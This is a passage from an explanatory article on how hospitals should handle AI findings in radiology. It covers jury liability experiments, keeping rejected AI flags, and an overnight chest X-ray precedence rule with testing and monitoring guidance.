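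The result gives hospitals another reason to have radiologists commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, but it shouldn't decide the matter. A second reading takes time, and the jurors judged a case in which that reading made no difference to the patient. If a department adds a ten-second first look only to satisfy a future jury, it spends the extra time without getting the independent reading that makes the arrangement useful. Radiology Business quotes Brian Sheppard, a law professor and one of the researchers, as saying that such results let hospitals weigh costs against benefits when choosing a workflow.

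### What mock verdicts cannot show

Mock jurors who read a short description don't hear expert witnesses, see the scan or watch a lawyer question the radiologist. A real jury also deliberates, and one confident member can change several minds. So the share of juries that would find against a radiologist may differ from the 72.9% of individual mock jurors who did. Many claims settle or collapse before trial, and in most countries a judge decides the rest without a jury.

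A patient also has to prove that the failure of care caused the harm, which can be hard if the bleed was already untreatable when the patient arrived. The percentages cover only the jurors' view of the radiologist's conduct.

Both experiments concern missed findings, so they don't show how jurors would judge a radiologist who accepted a false AI flag and sent a patient for a needless biopsy. If jurors judged that error as harshly, always agreeing with the AI would offer little protection. Attitudes may also change as people get used to AI. The pattern across versions of the same case is therefore better evidence than any single percentage, though neither predicts the outcome of a particular lawsuit.

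### Whether to keep rejected AI results

Given the jury experiments, it is understandable that some hospitals worry about old AI results. Under IHE's assessment profile, a rejected finding stays in the archive, but ordinary users can't see it. The ACR's 2026 practice parameter instead recommends against permanently storing AI output that no qualified user has included in the report.

The need for audits is a strong reason to keep rejected results. If a hospital deletes every flag its radiologists reject, the AI appears never to raise a false alarm. The hospital then can't calculate the AI's local false discovery rate, the kind of figure that made jurors more lenient. A radiologist who rightly rejects 500 flags and wrongly rejects one is better off if the hospital keeps all 501 on record.

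Patients have a claim to the results too. If the AI marked a patient's lung cancer a year before the diagnosis, the patient may reasonably want to know this and why nobody acted. Deleting the mark doesn't reliably hide it, because the image remains and an expert could run the software on it again. But the hospital would lose the context, such as the software version, the threshold and what else the AI had marked that day. Deleting a result after a complaint would also look like concealment, and a court may penalise it.

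The argument against retention is that it could change how radiologists read. If every rejected flag may appear in court, radiologists are safest accepting doubtful ones, or writing "pneumonia not excluded" and suggesting a CT scan. That protects the radiologist but subjects patients to more unnecessary tests. In the London breast screening study, always siding with the AI would have led, at best, to about 26 extra recalls for each extra cancer detected.

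Defensive agreement would also spoil the audit that results are mainly kept for, because false flags that radiologists accept count in the AI's favour. But the experiments measured jurors' opinions, so they provide no direct evidence that keeping results makes radiologists agree with the AI more often.

On balance, the case for keeping results is stronger, because a hospital can monitor the risk of defensive agreement with the blinded rereads described earlier, but nobody can audit results that no longer exist. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, which is too short for cancer because it may not come to light for years. It would make more sense to keep the AI results for as long as the images.

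### Recording a reason for disagreeing

A middle course is to keep the rejected result with a short reason written at the time, such as "nipple shadow" or "unchanged since 2023". In the Scottish screening study, more than half of the dismissed flags marked something that hadn't changed since the earlier mammogram, so a list of four or five common reasons would cover most cases.

An auditor can check a recorded reason for rejecting an AI mark against the image, the vendor can use it to see which false alarms recur, and the patient gets an explanation. The reason also shows that the radiologist considered the mark, which "rejected" alone does not. Neither jury experiment tested whether a recorded reason changes verdicts. The jurors' leniency towards the radiologist who read twice suggests that it might help the radiologist, but a reason that turns out to be wrong could hurt.

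The time radiologists spend giving reasons depends on the number of false flags. The rib fracture system would have produced about 16 a day, so at ten seconds each, giving reasons would take less than three minutes a day. A system that marks several tiny findings on every scan would take far longer, and radiologists would soon click the first reason on the list. The hospital should therefore require a reason only when the finding, if true, would change treatment or follow-up.

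Most reasons for dismissing an AI flag belong in the assessment log, not the report, which would otherwise fill up with things the patient doesn't have. But the report should include the reason if the treating team has already seen the flag. For example, if an emergency doctor has started antibiotics because the AI marked a pneumonia, the report should explain that the marked shadow is an old scar. Otherwise the doctor can't tell whether the radiologist disagreed with the mark or never saw it.

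### Whether unassessed AI output is a preliminary report

Suppose the AI marks pneumonia on an X-ray at 1 a.m., and an emergency doctor who can open unassessed AI results starts antibiotics. At 8 a.m., a radiologist who can't see the AI result signs the X-ray as clear. Who should have corrected the AI's finding depends partly on whether the hospital issued a preliminary report at 1 a.m.

Under the formal rules, the AI result didn't count as a reading. No physician interpreted the image to produce it, so Medicare can't pay an interpretation fee for it, and it isn't a recorded evaluation under UK rules. A hospital could add that the first human reading came from the doctor who prescribed the antibiotics, since that doctor also looked at the X-ray and made their own decision.

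But the result served as a preliminary report. The hospital chose to display it, a doctor relied on it, and the final report contradicted it. If a resident had written the same result, the department would have phoned the emergency doctor in the morning. Nobody phones about the AI result, because the radiologist doesn't know there is anything to correct. Labelling the output "decision support" or "not reviewed" doesn't remove the danger to the patient.

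The safest approach is to treat displayed AI output as a preliminary report for safety purposes. The hospital should store it with the time it appeared, tell the radiologist that the treating team could see it, and pass on any important correction. But the hospital should never count the output as a reading that satisfies the rules on who must evaluate the image.

Each party can then be held responsible for what it controlled. The treating doctor is responsible for acting on the AI result without looking at the image or the patient. The radiologist is responsible for the final reading, and for correcting an earlier result they knew the team had seen. The hospital is responsible for the access settings, for training the people who use the output, and for making sure the radiologist knows when the team has seen an earlier result. No signing or payment rule described here divides responsibility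 exactly this way, so a court might see it differently.

Assigning responsibility depends on knowing who saw which reading. IHE strongly recommends pairing its assessment profile with an audit trail that records when and where systems distribute and display AI results. Without one, a radiologist can't prove that the AI result was hidden from them, and a patient can't prove that it was on the emergency doctor's screen. Even a good audit trail shows only that the result was displayed, not that anyone looked at it. If the first treatment decision depends on an AI result, the doctor should therefore note that in the patient's record, along with their own reading of the image.

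## Writing and testing a precedence rule

A resident on call at 3 a.m. needs a precedence rule that fits on a page and covers the situations that come up in practice. The example below is for chest X-rays that emergency doctors order at night for suspected pneumonia. The AI and a resident read them overnight, and an attending reads them in the morning. A second attending is on call at home and can open images there.

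### A rule for overnight chest X-rays

On an ordinary night, the rule works like this:

1. The X-ray joins the resident's reading list when the AI finishes, or after five minutes if the AI hasn't finished.
2. The resident reads the image with the AI result hidden and records "pneumonia", "no pneumonia" or "uncertain".
3. The software then shows the AI result. The resident can revise the answer before releasing the preliminary report, and notes in it any remaining disagreement with the AI.
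4. The emergency doctor decides on treatment from the preliminary report and the patient's condition. Nobody outside radiology can open the AI result until the resident has assessed it.
5. By 9 a.m., the attending reads the image and records an answer, and only then opens the resident's report and the AI result. The attending's signed report becomes the current one, and the preliminary report stays on file.

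Six events need their own instructions:

| Event | Who hears about it | What the record shows | Who decides | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI positive, resident negative | Resident, then emergency doctor by phone | "No pneumonia", with the disagreement noted | Resident, or on-call attending if the answer would change treatment that night | 5 minutes for the resident, 30 for the attending |
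| AI negative, resident positive | Resident, then emergency doctor through the report | "Pneumonia", with the disagreement noted | Resident may keep the answer, but needs the on-call attending to withdraw it | Morning, or 30 minutes if the emergency doctor doubts the diagnosis |
| AI late | Resident, if the result contradicts the report | Both results, with their times | Resident | 15 minutes, then the task passes to the on-call attending |
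| AI unable to process the X-ray | Resident, and IT support after three failures in a row | "No AI result", with the reason | Resident | No waiting |
| AI updated after extra views | Resident | Both AI results, with the earlier one marked "superseded" | Resident, after reading the new view | 15 minutes, then the task passes to the on-call attending |
| Attending changes the result | Doctor now responsible for the patient, or the patient if at home, and the resident | Final report as current, with the time of the call and who took it | Attending decides the reading, treating doctor the treatment | Phone call within 30 minutes of signing |

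An "uncertain" answer follows the same route as "AI positive, resident negative". The time limits are examples, and a hospital with an attending in the building could set shorter ones. The rule covers only pneumonia, so a suspected large pneumothorax needs a separate rule with an immediate alert.

When the AI finds a pneumonia that the resident doesn't see, the resident asks the emergency doctor whether the answer matters that night. A patient with a high fever and low oxygen may get antibiotics anyway, so the disagreement can wait until morning, but it has to be settled that night if the patient is about to go home untreated. With the invented accuracy figures used earlier, the resident and the AI would disagree on two to five of every 20 X-rays. An attending who got a call about every disagreement would be up several times a night, and residents might start to hesitate before phoning.

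The rule makes it harder to drop a pneumonia finding than to add one. One reason is the mammography experiment in *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology*, where even experts dropped correct findings when the AI wrongly suggested doing so. The downside is that some patients get a few hours of unnecessary antibiotics, and their doctors may stop looking for another cause of the breathlessness. A hospital more worried about those harms could reasonably let residents withdraw a finding on their own.

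Someone must be responsible for each late AI result. *Integrating image analysis artificial intelligence with radiology reporting workflows (RIS and PACS)*, a 2026 consultation draft from the UK's Royal College of Radiologists, suggests that a radiologist who reported before the AI finished "may want to" review the images. An optional review can easily be missed at night, so the rule turns each late result that contradicts the report into a task with a deadline.

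Extra views can change the AI's answer. Suppose the AI labels a shadow on the front view as pneumonia, then drops the finding after a side view is taken 40 minutes later. The preliminary report must not change automatically, because the emergency doctor may already have acted on it. The resident reads the side view before seeing the new AI result, and phones the emergency doctor if the preliminary answer changes.

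### Failures and their visible signs

Documented cases of harm from unclear precedence between people and AI are scarce, which may partly reflect poor reporting. Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* carries a warning that many AI safety problems stay invisible unless users happen to report them, and that hospitals often can't link an event to a particular AI system. ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors only in August 2026, according to Taylor (2026), in *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*. Most of the failures below are therefore constructed:

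| Failure | Visible sign | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats on an AI result that a radiologist later rejects | Antibiotics ordered after the AI result but before any human reading | Constructed, though the FDA has warned of a similar misuse in stroke care |
| Two contradictory results both look current | Archive shows pneumonia, health record says "no pneumonia", and neither is marked as superseded | Constructed |
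| Each reader assumes the other checked | Two people opened the case, but neither recorded a decision on the finding | Illustrative case from the Royal College of Radiologists |
| Nobody owns an alert | Alert shows as delivered or opened, with no name and no action | Documented, without AI |
| A visible overlay unblinds a blinded read | Display log shows the AI's marks before the resident's first answer | Constructed from a Royal College of Radiologists warning |
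| X-ray waits for an AI result that never comes | Completed X-ray is on nobody's reading list after five minutes | Constructed |

The stroke warning is the FDA's *Intended Use of Imaging Software for Intracranial Large Vessel Occlusion* (2022), a letter to health care providers about software that flags blocked brain arteries. Real-world use suggested that some providers might not know the flags were only for prioritising scans. The FDA warned that relying on them for diagnosis could lead to injury or death, but described no individual case. It also said the software may not check every artery.

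HSIB's *Failures in communication or follow-up of unexpected significant radiological findings*, an English safety investigation, describes the best-documented failure, which didn't involve AI. A 76-year-old woman had a chest X-ray in an emergency department and was then treated for a heart attack. The X-ray report came 12 days later, after she had gone home, and raised possible lung cancer. The hospital wrote to the heart team and copied in her family doctor, but neither letter arrived. The heart team received an email, but nobody acted on it. Her family doctor found the report three months later, and she died of the disease within months. In just over 13 months, the NHS recorded 41 serious incidents in which staff hadn't acted on a radiology finding and a lung cancer diagnosis came late.

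HSIB concluded that opening a report does not reliably show that someone has taken it in. Acknowledging it should be a separate step, and even acknowledgement doesn't guarantee action. In the pneumonia rule, the attending's correction should therefore stay on an open list until the treating doctor records what they did, such as "antibiotics started" or "patient recalled".

The example of misplaced assumptions comes from *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026), guidance by the Royal College of Radiologists. A child with bleeding in the head had a CT scan at a hospital that used AI to prioritise such scans. The radiographer noticed the bleed but didn't flag it, assuming the AI would. The software wasn't approved for children, so the scan waited several hours. The College calls the case hypothetical in one place and "an anonymised clinical example"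 in another, so it is safer to treat it as an illustration. To guard against the same mistake, the overnight record should show "AI not used: patient under age limit" instead of a blank.

### Testing before the rule goes live

Testing should start with about a month of silent running, in which the AI analyses every overnight chest X-ray but its results stay hidden from the people treating patients. The hospital learns how long the AI takes at night, how many X-rays it can't process, and how often its readings differ from the resident's. At 20 X-rays a night, the hospital would collect about 600. If 60 of them showed pneumonia and the AI's measured sensitivity was 80%, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 70% to 90%. A month is therefore long enough to plan the workload but not to establish the AI's accuracy.

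The Royal College of Radiologists describes a similar audit for pneumothorax, first with the AI running silently and then in live use. The auditors also check what the emergency doctors wrote before the radiology report arrived, so the hospital can see whether AI improves the reading that guides treatment.

The audit also measures an "enhanced detection rate", which is the number of extra cases the AI found divided by all confirmed cases. If a hospital confirms 100 cases and the AI found five that the reports had missed, the rate is 5%. But one of the College's definitions counts any AI finding that the report doesn't confirm as a false positive, so the same five cases could count both for and against the AI. An expert should review each mismatch before anyone classifies it.

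The next test is to replay past disagreements on paper. The hospital takes perhaps 50 cases from the silent run, with their real times, and gives them separately to a resident, an emergency doctor and an attending. Using the rule, each writes down who should hear about the disagreement, who decides and by when. If their answers differ, the rule is unclear and needs rewriting. The replay also shows how often the on-call attending would have received a call, and which patients would have left before anyone resolved the disagreement. It can't show how residents will respond to the AI's marks, because nobody saw the marks during the silent run.

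The hospital can also use data from the silent run to set the threshold. In the invented example at the start, lowering the threshold from 50 to 30 raised the share of healthy patients with a false alarm from 5% to 25%. On a night with 18 healthy patients, that means four or five false alarms instead of about one. ACR recommends agreeing on acceptable performance before the local test begins, which makes it harder to excuse a disappointing result afterwards. The hospital could decide, for example, that residents can handle two false alarms a night, and then check whether the AI finds enough pneumonias at the threshold that produces that many. If the manufacturer has fixed the threshold, the hospital can only decide whether to use the product.

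One threshold may not suit every X-ray machine. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer mammography model and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one from the same maker. Many of the sickest patients at night are X-rayed in bed with a mobile machine, so the hospital should analyze those images separately.

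The last test is a drill with the AI switched off. A supervisor turns it off for a few hours without telling the reading staff in advance, while an extra radiologist stands by, and checks that:

- X-rays still reach the resident's list within five minutes
- the record shows "no AI result", and nobody takes that for "no pneumonia"
- radiographers still phone about obvious abnormalities
- the resident knows whom to call for technical help.

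The drill includes switching the AI back on. The AI may then return hours' worth of results within minutes, and each result that contradicts a preliminary report creates a task for the resident. Results for X-rays that the attending has already signed should go to the daytime mismatch review instead.

### What to measure and what should trigger a review

The triggers below are examples, and each hospital should adjust them to its own silent run.

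| Measure | How to count it | Example of a trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | X-rays where the resident's first answer and the AI's differ, as a share of X-rays with both | Up or down by a third from the silent run |
| Missed pneumonias | Resident's "no pneumonia" that the attending changes, as a share of all such answers | Double the earlier rate for two months |
| False alarms | Resident's "pneumonia" that the attending changes, as a share of all such answers | Double the earlier rate for two months |
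| Time to resolution | From the moment two answers conflict until a named person decides | More than one in ten over the limit |
| Old unassessed results | Positive AI results that nobody has assessed after 30 minutes | Any |
| AI failures | X-rays without an AI result, as a share of all eligible X-rays | Double the rate in the silent run |

The two kinds of overturned report need separate counts because the total can stay the same while the mix changes. Suppose that before the AI arrived, attendings changed 40 of 1,000 preliminary reports, 20 for missed pneumonias and 20 for false alarms. A year later they still change 40, but eight are for missed pneumonias and 32 for false alarms. Residents are missing fewer pneumonias but overcalling more. If the AI was positive in most of those 32 cases, the residents are probably following its mistakes.

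The slowest tenth of cases is more informative about time to resolution than the median, because half the disagreements may take three minutes to settle while a few patients wait hours.

The Royal College of Radiologists gives a rise in disagreement from 3% to 8% over two audit cycles as an example of a reason for closer monitoring. The likelihood that such a rise reflects a real change depends on the size of the audit. With 100 X-rays in each cycle, a rise from three disagreements to eight could easily be chance, but with 500 in each, the same percentage rise would be very unlikely to be chance.

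A fall in the disagreement rate also deserves a review. The AI may have improved, or the resident may be seeing its result too early, so a sudden fall is a good reason to check the display log.

Some events should trigger a review at once, whatever the monthly figures. These include a patient being treated on an AI result that nobody had assessed, two contradictory results that both look current, and any change to the AI software, the X-ray machines, the image processing or the way results appear on screen.

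Routine updates can have large effects. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast screening site where an upgrade to the mammography software tripled the AI's recall rate, to nearly half of all examinations. The site had to set a new threshold. After an update to an AI that measures lung nodules, an audit ran the same scans through both versions. The versions disagreed on the number of nodules in 80% of cases, and their size measurements differed enough to alter follow-up in about 20% of patients. A hospital can run the same comparison on a few hundred stored X-rays before it accepts an update.

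Somebody also needs the authority to act on a trigger. The College wants each department to name someone who is responsible for monitoring and reports regularly to the clinical director. That person won't usually be there at night, so the on-call attending should be able to hide the AI results from everyone until morning. Residents would then read without the AI, as they did in the drill.

### What the radiology societies recommend

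Neither ACR nor the College provides a complete precedence rule. The table shows how far their guidance goes on each question:

| Question | ACR | Royal College of Radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Who sees which result first? | No order given | AI should finish before a person starts reading, but trainees should read without seeing its result |
| What do clinicians act on meanwhile? | Preliminary reports, but not AI output that no qualified user has worked into the report | An urgent AI finding should move the scan up the reading list |
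| Who settles a disagreement? | Not stated | Radiologists remain responsible for the interpretation, with no procedure for an overnight dispute |
| Which version stands? | The final report | The report that a named human author has approved |
| How quickly? | "As soon as possible" for significant changes | Left to local procedures |

ACR's AI practice parameter took effect on 1 October 2026. ACR describes such documents as educational tools, not a legal standard of care. According to the parameter, some US states may require doctors to report the AI output. It also suggests that practices may track how often users override the AI.

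ACR's definition of a "qualified end-user" causes a problem for the overnight rule. ACR recommends that only qualified end-users use the AI, and defines them as licensed practitioners who can interpret images independently, without AI. It doesn't explain whether a resident counts. On a strict reading, a resident shouldn't assess an AI result alone at night or mention it in a preliminary report. A US hospital could decide that residents qualify after a certain stage of training, or it could hide the AI result until an attending is available, though the patient would then lose the benefit of the AI overnight. The hospital should write down which option it has chosen.

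ACR's separate parameter on communication, revised in 2025, offers guidance on how to communicate the attending's correction, though it doesn't mention AI. A phone call or conversation is acceptable, and so is an electronic message if the system documents that someone received and acknowledged it. If the treating doctor can't be reached quickly, telling the patient directly may be appropriate.

The Royal College of Radiologists comes closest to specifying a reading order, but parts of its draft conflict with each other. The College wants the AI to finish before a person starts reading, and describes a completion message that moves the X-ray onto the reading list. Without a time limit, a failed analysis could keep an X-ray off the list, so the overnight rule limits the wait to five minutes.

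The College also wants trainees to form their own view before they see the AI's. Yet it recommends that reading lists include a column for the AI's findings, and a resident who sees "consolidation" there is no longer blinded to the AI's reading. To keep residents blinded, the hospital would have to hide that column from them and stop the AI from reordering their list for pneumonia.

Marks on the image raise the same difficulty. The draft accepts "secondary capture", a stored copy of the image with the marks drawn in, but warns that a trainee can't "unsee" the marks. It prefers formats that let the reader switch marks on and off, and the overnight rule depends on such a format.

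The Royal College of Radiologists' *Standards for interpretation and reporting of imaging investigations* (2025) says that reports should identify AI-generated content and that a named person should approve it. The College also encourages a delay of up to two minutes before others can open a report, so that the author can correct typing errors. Once someone else has opened the report, any change needs version control and a notification to the people who use the report. If a hospital applies this rule to preliminary reports, a resident who revises an answer at 3:10 has to tell whoever read the 3:05 version.

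The overnight rule may also meet resistance because it adds steps. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. releases guidance on integrating AI into radiology workflow*, the College asked in the first edition of its workflow guidance that AI add no burden for radiologists, and the draft keeps that standard. Recording an answer before seeing the AI's takes a few seconds per X-ray, and the phone calls take longer. The hospital can measure both in the first month and drop any step that never changes a decision.

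AuntMinnie's *ACR, SIIM approve AI practice parameter, launch Assess-AI registry* reports that facilities that follow the AI parameter can earn a designation called ARCH-AI. The parameter asks them to document which systems send images to the AI and receive its results, but not whose reading prevails. A hospital can therefore follow the parameter without having settled precedence, so someone judging its workflow should ask to see that rule separately.
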